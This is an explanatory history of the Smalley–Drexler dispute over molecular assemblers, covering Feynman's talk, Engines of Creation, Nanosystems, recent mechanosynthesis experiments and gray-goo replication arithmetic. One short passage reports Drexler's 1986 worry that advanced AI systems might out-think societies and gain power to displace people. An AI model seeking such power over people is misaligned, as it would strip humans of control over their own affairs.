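# Background to the Smalley–Drexler Debate: Engines of Creation, Nanosystems and Gray Goo

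## Eric Drexler, Engines of Creation and the Foresight Institute

From 2001 to 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley and the engineer Eric Drexler argued in print over whether molecular assemblers could exist. Drexler used the term for programmable molecular machines that would build structures by guiding reactive molecules to chosen sites. Smalley worked at Rice University and had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He opened the dispute in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American. Drexler and several colleagues replied that year, and the two men finished with an exchange of letters in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. According to *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021), Smalley's main objection was that the "fingers" such a machine needs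 would be too fat and too sticky to control a reaction. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, control reactions without them. The two also quarrelled about public fear, because Smalley wanted to dismiss "gray goo", the scenario in which self-copying machines consume the living world.

Although Smalley attacked Drexler's work, he credited Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* with getting him interested in nanotechnology. The anthropologist Toumey (2005) writes in *Apostolic Succession* that Smalley used to describe himself as "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to influential people at Rice.

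### Feynman's talk and the 1981 paper

Histories of nanotechnology usually start on 29 December 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman spoke to the American Physical Society at Caltech. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) was impressed by how much living cells do in a tiny space and asked how people might build and control things on that scale. He suggested working downwards, with an operator using mechanical hands a quarter of normal size to build hands a quarter of that size, making ten copies at each stage. This would eventually produce a billion tiny lathes, each 1/4,000 of full scale, which together would need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe (a billion divided by 4,000 cubed). Feynman also foresaw that small parts would stick together, and compared the problem to a man with molasses on his hands trying to put down a glass. Finally, he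 asked whether people could one day arrange atoms one by one, excluding chemically unstable arrangements, and he saw nothing in physics to prevent it.

Feynman's talk probably had much less influence than its fame suggests. Toumey searched for citations of it in scientific journals and found three from the 1960s and four from the 1970s. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the scanning tunnelling microscope that let researchers see and move single atoms, told Toumey that the talk had not influenced them. Drexler had started forming his ideas before he read Feynman. He came across a mention of the talk in Physics Today while looking for references for his first paper.

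Drexler published *Molecular engineering* (1981) in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences while he was at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory. He proposed starting from molecules instead of working down from large machines, as Feynman had suggested. Cells already contain parts built to atomic specification, he argued, so engineers could borrow and copy those parts without having to build a series of ever smaller machines. A table in the paper pairs struts with microtubules, electric motors with the rotary motors that propel swimming bacteria, bearings with single chemical bonds, and the punched tapes that control machine tools with the genetic system.

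The obvious obstacle was that nobody could predict how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape into which it folds determines what it can do. Drexler replied that prediction and design are different problems. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could have foreseen the result, while an engineer can choose to use only sequences whose folding is easy to predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If just one in 10^700 folds predictably, there are still 10^600 usable sequences. The arithmetic shows that usable sequences are plentiful, but not that anyone can find them, since a search at odds of one in 10^700 would never end. Drexler's argument therefore depends on his further claim that designers could place charged, oily and cross-linking groups to force a chain into a stable shape.

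Drexler acknowledged that his argument went from step to step "by close analogies", not by mathematical proof. People accept without asking for a blueprint that a clockmaker could make a clock from zirconium, and he thought the same standard should apply to molecular machinery.

### The route to assemblers

*Engines of Creation* presented this argument to the general public. In the foreword, Marvin Minsky, an MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence rather than a chemist, called the thinking "technically sound" and praised Drexler for supporting each important step in several ways. Drexler uses "nanotechnology" in the book to mean technology that handles individual atoms and molecules with precision, in contrast to the "bulk technology" used to make everything from flint axes to silicon chips. Scientists later broadened the term to cover most research at the nanometre scale, and Drexler's original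 concept is now called "molecular nanotechnology".

The first chapter of *Engines of Creation* starts with what genetic engineers could already do in 1986. A gene-synthesis machine adds nucleotides, the letters of DNA, to a growing chain in a programmed order. Bacterial enzymes cut and splice short chains into whole genes, and living bacteria then make the proteins those genes encode. Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin made this way. Drexler expected that if biochemists could also design protein chains that fold into chosen shapes, they would produce motors, bearings and moving parts from protein. At first, these parts would assemble themselves, because parts with matching bumps, charges and oily patches stick together when they collide in water. Molecular biologists had already mixed the proteins and DNA of the T4 virus in a test tube and obtained working viruses.

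Protein is a poor engineering material, however. It stops working when it dries out, freezes when chilled and cooks when heated. Drexler therefore proposed using protein machines to build their own replacements from something tougher. A simple machine might act like an enzyme, adding carbon atoms to a small spot, layer on layer, to form a diamond fibre over fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium.

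A more capable protein machine would read instructions from a molecular tape, as a ribosome does, but would attach small molecules anywhere on a workpiece, not just at the end of a chain. Drexler imagines a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist who stirs reagents together can seldom remove one particular hydrogen, such as the one "five up and three across" from a certain bump. A machine can select that atom by gripping the molecule and bringing the reagent to the right spot. Making or breaking chemical bonds at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules is called mechanosynthesis.

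*Engines of Creation* describes protein machines that would make small, solid devices of metal, ceramic or diamond, including assemblers. Depending on their design, assemblers could tolerate acid or vacuum. They would use almost any reactive molecule known to chemists as a tool and bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern". They could also build more assemblers.

A replicator is a system that can make copies of itself, and an assembler is not one merely because it can build things. To copy itself, it would also need instructions, materials, energy and supporting machinery, including something like the molecular computer that Drexler expected to direct it. A ribosome makes proteins, including its own, but it does not multiply by itself in a test tube. The cell that contains it can multiply because it also has DNA, fuel and many enzymes. An assembler fixed to a factory bench and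 dependent on outside instructions would likewise not be a replicator.

*A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) describes Drexler's assembler as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. This definition does not mention self-replication, but Drexler sometimes linked the two ideas in public. According to the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he was lecturing widely about "replicating assemblers" by 1985.

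### The argument from biology

Drexler's main evidence that assemblers could work is that cells already contain many working molecular machines. Muscle proteins reach, grab and pull, enzymes hold small molecules together until a bond forms, and ribosomes follow coded instructions. Drexler adds that engineers can combine parts with basic functions into complex machines, that chemical reactions can join atoms in many ways, and that molecular machines can direct reactions by program. He concludes that "assemblers definitely are feasible".

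Drexler also uses biology to answer most objections. One objection is that, under the uncertainty principle of quantum physics, a particle cannot stay in an exact location. Drexler replies that this makes electrons fuzzy, but that the comparatively heavy nucleus gives an atom as a whole a fairly definite position, without which molecules would not exist.

He takes heat more seriously, because it keeps every part of a molecular machine vibrating. He points to the copying of DNA, which in some cells goes wrong less than once in 100 billion operations. Cells reach that figure by proofreading, and Drexler thought assemblers might well need to do the same. According to his 1981 paper, the final error rate is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the rate at which the checker misses them. A machine that misplaced one part in 100,000, with a checker that missed one mistake in a million, would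 have one wrong part in 100 billion.

If heat or quantum uncertainty ruled out molecular machines in general, cells could not exist, so these replies answer the objections as stated. The error rate of DNA copying is weaker evidence for what a machine building in diamond could achieve. DNA has four bases that pair by shape, and the copying enzyme can detect a bad pair and cut it out. A machine building in diamond would need some other way to detect and remove a misplaced carbon atom, and cells offer no model for that.

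Another objection is that evolution would have produced assemblers long ago if they were possible and useful. Drexler answers that evolution moves by small changes and can't shut a cell down to refit it. The whole system of DNA, RNA and ribosomes makes proteins, so life had no real opportunity to try anything else. He had written in 1981 that, by the objector's logic, nerves must carry signals faster than wires and the wheel must be useless. This is a good reply, but if cells could never have evolved assemblers, then cells are not examples of them either.

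### Where the precedent stops

Drexler accepts part of this. He writes that no cell makes diamond fibre, and that the way an assembler would turn and move molecules under programmed control is "unlike anything in a living cell". The biological evidence shows that machines of molecular size can follow a program at ordinary temperatures with few errors. But his working examples are soft, flexible molecules in water, and each handles a narrow range of ingredients. A ribosome joins some twenty kinds of amino acid, always with the same type of bond at the end of the chain. An assembler is supposed to be stiff, to work in a vacuum if necessary, and to handle nearly any chemistry, but the existence of ribosomes doesn't show that any of this is possible.

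Another difficulty is that "virtually any stable pattern" describes finished products, but a machine that adds a few atoms at a time has to pass through every half-built stage. Each stage must hold together long enough for the next step and leave room for the tool to get in. A structure could be stable once complete and still have no workable order of assembly. Drexler had been more careful about the range of possible products in 1981, when he wrote that "one may speculate" that it includes most structures of technological interest. Five years later, he made a claim close to that speculation part of his description of the assembler.

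In 1981 Drexler argued that anyone who doubted that advanced molecular machines could be built had to maintain at least one of three things: that protein design would remain infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines could not be made of proteins, or that protein machines could not build a second generation from other materials.

Drexler was right about protein design, and early. In a 1988 postscript to the paper, he cited alpha-4, a protein that Lynne Regan and William DeGrado had designed from first principles even though the problem of predicting natural folds remained unsolved. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. The biochemist Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's paper had been a key motivation for thinking about the problem. The biochemist David Baker won a Nobel Prize for computational protein design in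 2024. In his Nobel lecture, Baker (2024) compared the roughly 10^15 proteins found in nature with the 10^130 possible sequences of just 100 amino acids. Designers can now explore sequences not found in nature.

Complex protein machinery was never really in doubt, since cells contain it. In 2003, Smalley questioned the move from protein to tougher materials. He said that enzymes need water and asked what chemistry would do their work in a dry machine. Drexler replied that his assemblers would need no enzymes and referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. Even if those calculations are right, showing that a dry machine would run doesn't show how proteins could build one.

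Drexler's test was whether anyone could name "some general principle precluding success". That is a fair demand to make of Smalley, who claimed that assemblers were impossible, and the ribosome is strong evidence against that claim. But it is much weaker support for the claim that assemblers "definitely are feasible", because a project can break no known law and still have no workable route.

### Forecasts and design-ahead

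In *Engines*, published in 1986, Drexler expected these developments to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. The opening chapter gives no calculation behind the range. The closest support is expert opinion about proteins, such as a guess by William Rastetter of Genentech that scientists might be designing enzymes from scratch in less than ten or fifteen years. Drexler sounded less definite in *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 popular book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. Its chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* calls the precise path and timetable "unpredictable" because they depend on which goals people choose to work on.

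Although the date was so uncertain, Drexler argued for preparing early because engineers can design products for assemblers to build before any assembler exists, which he called design-ahead. The first chapter of *Engines* gives the example of a mechanical computer with moving parts a few atoms wide. Its signals would travel about 100,000 times more slowly than the electrical signals in the computers of the day, but only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in about a tenth of the time. Drexler could estimate the computer's size and speed in 1986, even though nobody could build it yet.

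If many such designs are ready when the first assembler arrives, its effects could follow very quickly, leaving little time for a society that has not already begun to discuss them. Drexler warned that waiting could cost millions of lives "and perhaps end life on Earth", and he proposed safeguards later in the book. Even moderate odds that assemblers will be built would be enough to justify early discussion. The predicted speed of the change is harder to accept, because designs drawn up in advance have to assume what assemblers will be able to do. If the first ones can make only a few kinds of structure, most of the designs will have to wait for more capable assemblers.

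### The Foresight Institute

Christine Peterson and Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people in this way. The press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) says the founding was a response to *Engines* and quotes Drexler's hope that "a sound set of ideas" would be spreading by the time nanotechnology seized public attention. MIT Technology Review says the institute's stated goal was to organise discussion of the technology's technical and social implications. It adds that the founders, who were then married, took it for granted that nanotechnology would bring rapid change.

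The Institute held its first conference on 27–29 October 1989, for 150 invited participants. An earthquake had struck the Bay Area ten days earlier, and most sessions moved from Stanford to a hotel in Palo Alto. The programme, *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, lists the chemical company DuPont as the financial backer and covers laboratory research, economics and risk assessment. Tracy Handel of DuPont spoke on protein design and John Foster of IBM on imaging and positioning atoms. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who later wrote a famous warning about the technology, asked what anyone could do with a trillion processors. Drexler outlined a paper design for an assembler that would position molecules with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom.

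In its anniversary history, *1989*, the Institute separates two ideas behind that meeting: building molecular machines and getting those machines to build more machines. It says the world has caught up with the first idea, while self-reproducing systems remain "the frontier". The first claim is fair if it refers to the artificial molecular machines that chemists now make, but a general-purpose assembler would be a far larger achievement.

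Since 1993 the Institute has also awarded the *Feynman Prizes* for work that advances the construction of atomically precise products by molecular machines. It now gives two a year, one for theory and one for experiment, each worth $5,000. Baker won in 2004 and the chemist Fraser Stoddart in 2007, years before either received a Nobel Prize. Winners do not necessarily support Drexler's programme. R. Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard, who won in 2000, told Toumey about spending a huge amount of energy "putting distance between myself and Drexler". James Tour of Rice, who won in 2008, was also hostile when Toumey asked about Drexler's influence.

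In 2026 the Institute runs grants, fellowships and events. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offer funding, computing power and workspace in San Francisco and Berlin to projects that use AI for science and safety, including automated nanotechnology. The Institute also still offers the Feynman Grand Prize, which it dates to 1996. The $250,000 prize, so far unclaimed, is for the first team to build and demonstrate a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device.

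## Nanosystems: calculations, critics and laboratory tests

The calculations to which Drexler referred Smalley began as notes for "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering", a course he taught at Stanford in 1988. Early versions of some chapters went into his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. Minsky supervised the thesis, and MIT's catalogue lists it under the Department of Architecture. *Nanosystems* followed in 1992. Although its claims depend mostly on chemistry and physics, the Association of American Publishers gave it that year's award for the best computer science book.

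*Nanosystems* has three parts. The first covers the physics of very small machines, including how far heat shakes a component out of place, how often components break and how much energy they waste. In the second, Drexler designs bearings, gears, motors, mechanical computers and factories, mostly in diamondoid, his word for stiff, strongly bonded solids resembling diamond. The third considers how engineers might progress from proteins and ordinary chemistry to building such machines.

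### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler could not test his designs by building them, so he tried to avoid areas where the science was unsettled, or to choose designs that would still work if the uncertain values turned out to be unfavorable. His precedent was the British Interplanetary Society, whose members argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon.

Drexler aimed to set a lower limit on what is possible. If a clumsy design with wide safety margins would work, later engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well. He didn't expect anyone to build the machines he drew, because nobody had the tools at the time and he thought that anyone who later had them would also have better designs.

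Safety margins help when an engineer knows what might go wrong but not exactly how badly. They do not protect against a side reaction the engineer never considered, or supply the missing route from proteins to the first machine.

### One mechanosynthetic step

The basic operation in *Nanosystems* is mechanosynthesis. A step starts when a reactive molecule binds to the tip of a tool. The tool moves the molecule to a chosen site on the workpiece, in a vacuum or an inert gas so that it doesn't react with anything else on the way. The tool then presses the molecule against the site until a new bond forms, and withdraws.

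Withdrawing the tool is the delicate step, because the transferred atoms are now bonded to both the tool and the workpiece, and pulling strains both bonds. If the bond to the tool breaks, the atoms stay where the designer wanted them. If the bond to the workpiece breaks, the tool takes the atoms away again, and if the workpiece itself breaks, the tool pulls a piece out of it.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes Drexler's example of how to control this. The tool carries a molecule ending in a carbon atom with unused bonding capacity, and inserts that end into a strained double bond on the workpiece. It then twists by 90 degrees, which weakens the connection by breaking one of the two components of a double bond, and pulls to break the other.

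### How far heat moves the tool

A tool at room temperature never stays still, and if it wanders too far it may react with the wrong atom. A simple model treats the tip as a weight on a spring. The typical spread in its position is

σ = √(kT/k_s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the stiffness of the spring. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ comes to about 0.02 nanometres.

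If the nearest wrong site is one carbon–carbon bond length away, or 0.154 nanometres, stretching the spring that far takes ½k_s x² of energy, which is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 29 kT. The Boltzmann factor, e^(−E/kT), gives the likelihood of finding the tip at the wrong site relative to the right one, and is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ here.

The factor is very sensitive to stiffness, which appears in the exponent. Halving the stiffness to 5 newtons per metre raises the factor to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and at 1 newton per metre it rises to about 0.06, far too high for manufacturing. This is another reason to prefer a stiff material like diamond to protein.

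The spring example simplifies the error model in *Nanosystems*, which also covers rods that bend, quantum motion, and forces that change as the tool approaches the workpiece. The example also counts only errors in position. A tip in the right place can still produce the wrong reaction, and most of the later argument with chemists was about that problem.

### The arm and the factory

The robot arm in *Nanosystems* would be about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two long-standing advocates of molecular manufacturing, count 49 parts and about 4 million atoms in the arm, excluding its base, controls and power supply. Drexler estimated that the arm might make one error in 10¹⁵ operations while working at room temperature in a vacuum. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so placing them one at a time at that rate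 would leave about 50 million errors, and a large product would need enough redundancy to work despite them.

Drexler also sketched a much cruder "minimal" machine with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle describe how it would float in a liquid containing ready-made feedstock molecules and take its power and instructions from pressure waves. Helium inside would keep its workspace inert. At some 200 operations a second, it could build something as complex as itself in about a day. It could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. If each atom took one operation, products would average 0.2 errors each, and about four in five would have none.

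Chapter 14 of Nanosystems describes a factory that would build products big enough to see. Machinery described in the preceding chapter would first sort molecules from the feedstock with a series of selective receptors. Belts and rollers would then bring reactive molecules together for routine steps, while arms would handle more varied work. The factory would join the resulting small blocks into larger ones until the product was complete. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that such a factory would fit on a desktop and could make more factories, but would contain no "roaming, replicating nanobots".

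### The chemists' objections

Critics had begun criticizing these designs before the book came out. The science journalist Simson Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists for his *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), a debate with Drexler in the magazine Whole Earth Review. Many laughed, and others refused to comment.

Robert Silby, a chemistry professor at MIT, complained that Drexler treated molecules as solid machine parts: "He bangs them and they go." Real molecules vibrate and bend. Drexler replied that everything vibrates and bends, and machines work anyway. He had also calculated how heat would affect his mechanical computers and assembler arms. His reply is reasonable, since the spring calculation shows that vibration becomes manageable if the parts are stiff enough.

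Rick Danheiser, also a chemistry professor at MIT, objected to particular structures that "can't possibly exist". One of Drexler's computer parts contained a ring of four carbon atoms resembling cyclobutadiene, a molecule that starts reacting with itself at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler pointed out that this reaction requires two rings to meet, and rings fixed inside a machine never would. He telephoned Danheiser, who by Drexler's account agreed. Garfinkel continued to argue that the rings would "disintegrate". Drexler had the stronger argument, though it depends on the machine keeping every stray reactive molecule away.

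Garfinkel's objection about tools was stronger. In living things, he wrote, nearly every molecular fragment needs its own specialised protein, because other proteins either cannot grip it or cannot release it. He asked how a few tools could build a wide range of products. Drexler answered that organic chemists and factories already make complicated things through long series of simple operations. But a chemist can purify a mixture of products and discard the failures, while a machine adding atoms to a single workpiece has to get each step right or repair the mistake.

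Garfinkel also complained that nobody could win such an argument against Drexler. If a chemist showed that one structure would fall apart, Drexler could draw another. The complaint is fair, but it follows from what Drexler was trying to show, since one workable design would prove him right no matter how many others were refuted. Philip Ball, who reviewed the finished book for Nature in 1993, suggested instead that chemical methods might achieve some of Drexler's aims more directly.

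### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Garfinkel pointed out in 1990 that a robot arm could easily pick up a lone atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but would be hard to make release it. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally handle reactive molecules, not single atoms, and admitted that his wording had sometimes suggested otherwise.

Smalley made the same objection famous. In Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a Los Angeles Times interview from Foresight's November 1997 conference, he already spoke of "fat fingers and sticky fingers". He said a reaction closely involves 10 or 20 atoms, each free to move in three directions, so a chemist must control up to 60 motions at once. But he also said that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it."

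By 2001 Smalley had withdrawn that concession. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, in Scientific American, has a subheading with the question of how soon Drexler's robots will arrive and the answer "never". In passages that Hal Finney (2001) copied to an internet mailing list, Smalley argued that an arm inserting an atom must also control all the atoms around it, and so needs an extra manipulator for each one. The reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, he argued, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit. They are also too sticky, because the atom being moved will often cling to them.

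Both objections concern mechanosynthesis, not self-replication, so they would apply equally to an assembler fixed to a bench.

Drexler replied in 2003 that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and need no fingers to hold them. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose a different target. This answers Smalley's objection about fingers as he stated it, because ordinary reactions also involve dozens of atomic motions and chemists don't steer each atom separately.

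Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one the designer wants. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and targets that work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list". Experiments were needed to find out how long the list was.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review during the exchange. The closest to this was the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The US Congress had requested an assessment of "molecular self-assembly", in which components come together by themselves, and the committee chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well.

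The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science. It compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on reaching space by rocket, which was written decades before anyone could do it. But many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

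The National Research Council did not endorse Smalley's claim of impossibility either. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term designs. The Foresight Institute welcomed the report with a headline about its call for experiments.

### Moving atoms in the laboratory

Researchers had already done some relevant experiments. By 1990 they had positioned single xenon atoms on nickel, although xenon binds only weakly to the metal. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used current from a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, which required breaking strong bonds. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the same kind of microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

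These experiments showed that chemistry at a chosen site was possible, but currents and voltages drove much of it. Mechanosynthesis is supposed to use position and force instead. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues came closer to this when they moved selected single atoms mechanically, with gentle pressure from the tip of an atomic force microscope.

A persistent problem was that nobody knew exactly which atoms were at the end of the microscope's tip. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, got around this by inverting the arrangement, as *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes. The team scattered tall, identical molecules over one silicon surface and moved a second piece of silicon, with a flat top, above them. Each molecule acts as a microscope tip that images the flat silicon and can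 also react with it. The team removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials with no voltage applied.

In June 2026 the company reported adding carbon to a silicon surface and removing silicon from it. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, a small cage of atoms on three legs. A germanium atom at the top holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine cap. The operators remove the iodine with a voltage, line the tool up with the target, switch the voltage off and bring the surfaces together. A bond forms between carbon and silicon. The operators then pull back and take an image. If nothing has changed, they try again slightly deeper.

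This is very close to the step Drexler described, but problems arose when the tool was withdrawn. The calculated strengths of the germanium–carbon and silicon–carbon bonds differ by less than 1 percent, so theory could not predict which would break. The tool left its carbon on the silicon in 107 of 197 trials (54 percent). In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. They attribute this to changing a single atom, although they also changed the legs. They used the tool to remove about ten atoms in sequence to make an L shape, and showed that they could pick up a silicon atom left behind by mistake.

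The companion paper, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), shows that preparing the surface can matter as much as redesigning the tool. The team used the original germanium tool on silicon covered with hydrogen. They first removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive site of the right shape. The tool then placed its carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 trials, which were separate from the 197 trials in the other experiment. Nine such placements made an X of 18 carbon atoms.

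Cowie and colleagues also extended pairs of carbon atoms into four-atom chains. Making two chains side by side took four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, about 70 percent of attempts would complete all four without an error. In nine of the 351 trials across these steps, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surface instead. One possible cause is that the tool bends sideways, the problem Drexler's stiff arm was meant to avoid.

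These results count against Smalley's strongest claims. The tools made and broke strong bonds at chosen sites without a finger for every atom, an enzyme or any liquid. His "short list" has held up better. So far the company's list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon pairs and extending them into short chains. It has not made a block of diamond or a moving part.

The error rates are also far from those in *Nanosystems*. A run of 163 successes without a failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 2 percent. It would take about 300 million successes in a row to demonstrate the one error in 10⁸ that Drexler allowed his crudest machine. The trials also took place at temperatures where heat disturbs the tool much less than at room temperature.

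Freitas and Merkle co-authored all three papers and helped raise the money for the 2026 work. Everyone who signed the June paper works or has worked for the company, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private.

The apparatus is a laboratory microscope, not an assembler. Each molecular tool delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and the operators then move the silicon to a fresh one and repeat the step. Drexler's factory would have to reload its own tools and carry out around a million steps a second.

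## Gray goo: the growth arithmetic and its physical limits

Drexler also assumes a rate of a million steps a second in chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation*, where he works out how fast replicators could multiply. He based the figure on enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second. The mathematician John von Neumann had outlined the principles of self-copying machines in 1951. In a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson warned that such machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

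### A thousand seconds per copy

Drexler's replicator has several robot arms, a tape of instructions, a tape reader, machinery for processing chemicals and a simple mechanical computer. Each arm contains about a million atoms and the computer about 100 million. The total is less than 150 million, but Drexler assumes a billion to leave a wide margin. Working at a million atoms a second, the replicator copies itself in 10⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take to replicate under good conditions.

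Because each copy can also build copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine has become 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736. If only the original machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in those ten hours, and after a century the pile would amount to a speck.

If the atoms weigh as much as carbon atoms, one replicator has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and those 68 billion machines together weigh only 1.4 milligrams. The time needed to reach a total mass M is

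t = 1,000 seconds × log₂(M ÷ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg)

| Total mass | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 milligrams | 36 | 10 hours |
| One tonne | 65 | 18 hours |
| The Earth | 138 | 38 hours |
| The Sun | 156 | 43 hours |

Drexler correctly says the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. He says they would outweigh the Sun and planets after another four hours, but that would take about five.

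He also says that none of this would happen, because the bottle of chemicals the replicators float in would have "run dry long before". Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. Replicators doubling at this rate would need all of it after 29 hours, nine hours before they weighed as much as the Earth. Growth stops when material or energy runs out, and slower copying would only postpone that. A replicator that took ten times as long to copy itself would still produce a tonne of replicators in about a week, if it had enough material.

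Drexler's main purpose in chapter 4 was to explain cheap manufacturing. He described a rocket engine growing in a vat of milky fluid full of assemblers that had copied themselves and then received new instructions. He wrote that, with the right design, an assembler system would differ from a replicator only in its programming. Self-copying machines were therefore central to his 1986 picture of manufacturing.

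### The passage in chapter 11

In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warns that replicators built by assemblers could outcompete living organisms because they would have better components, just as early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers. Artificial plants with leaves as efficient as solar cells could crowd out real plants and leave animals nothing to eat. Tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything could blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

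The replicators in chapter 4's calculation live on prepared chemicals in a bottle, but the ones in chapter 11 have to find food outdoors, break it down, and survive sunlight and weather while copying themselves. Doubling arithmetic can't show that a machine could do this, and Drexler gives no design for one. Bacteria show that tiny replicators can live on other organisms, but each kind digests only certain materials and needs suitable conditions.

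According to Drexler, people who followed nanotechnology already called this the "gray goo problem". The replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that something could out-compete all life and still be less inspiring than "a single species of crabgrass". Engines of Creation mentions gray goo in only two paragraphs and a note, but Omni magazine brought the idea to a much larger readership in November 1986.

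The same chapter treats advanced artificial intelligence as a parallel threat. Drexler thought AI systems might out-think whole societies and gain enough knowledge and power to displace people. He added that winning the competition would not make AI systems, or replicators, better than what they replaced.

### Drexler's safeguards

Drexler thought people could contain accidents. Researchers could keep early replicators isolated and build in counters that stopped them after a set number of copies. They could also make the machines depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, so that any escaped replicator would starve. If the design also prevented the replicators from evolving, later generations could not lose these restrictions.

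Other safeguards restricted access to assemblers. Most users would get limited assemblers that could make only certain products. Anyone who wanted to experiment with more capable ones could use a sealed laboratory, a tiny device that would let out information but no hardware and would destroy its contents if someone broke in.

Drexler worried more about theft and deliberate abuse, because a hostile designer can leave out the counter and the special nutrient. He proposed the active shield, an automated defence modelled on the immune system, in which nanomachines would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators. Bill Joy later argued that the shields would themselves be dangerous. Neil Jacobstein, who led the work on the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines, partly agreed. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that skilled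 attackers could turn such a system against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease, but he still thought it worth having.

### Freitas's calculation

Joy's essay prompted the first detailed attempt to work out how an outbreak would proceed, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Freitas used "global ecophagy" to mean the conversion of the biosphere into replicators. At the time he worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers.

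Freitas assumed a smaller and faster replicator than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms, two arms and a copying time of about 100 seconds. If raw material were always within reach, the descendants of one such machine could convert all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of Earth's living matter in a little over two hours. Replicators made mostly of carbon could incorporate at most 23 percent of that mass, leaving the rest as sludge.

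In practice, replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres a second from a single site would need about a month to cover the Earth. A determined attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 sites. Shortages of particular elements could also slow the replicators. Some designs in *Nanosystems* need so much sulfur that gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a substitute. Ordinary rock contains little carbon and very little usable energy, so the replicators would have trouble consuming the planet itself.

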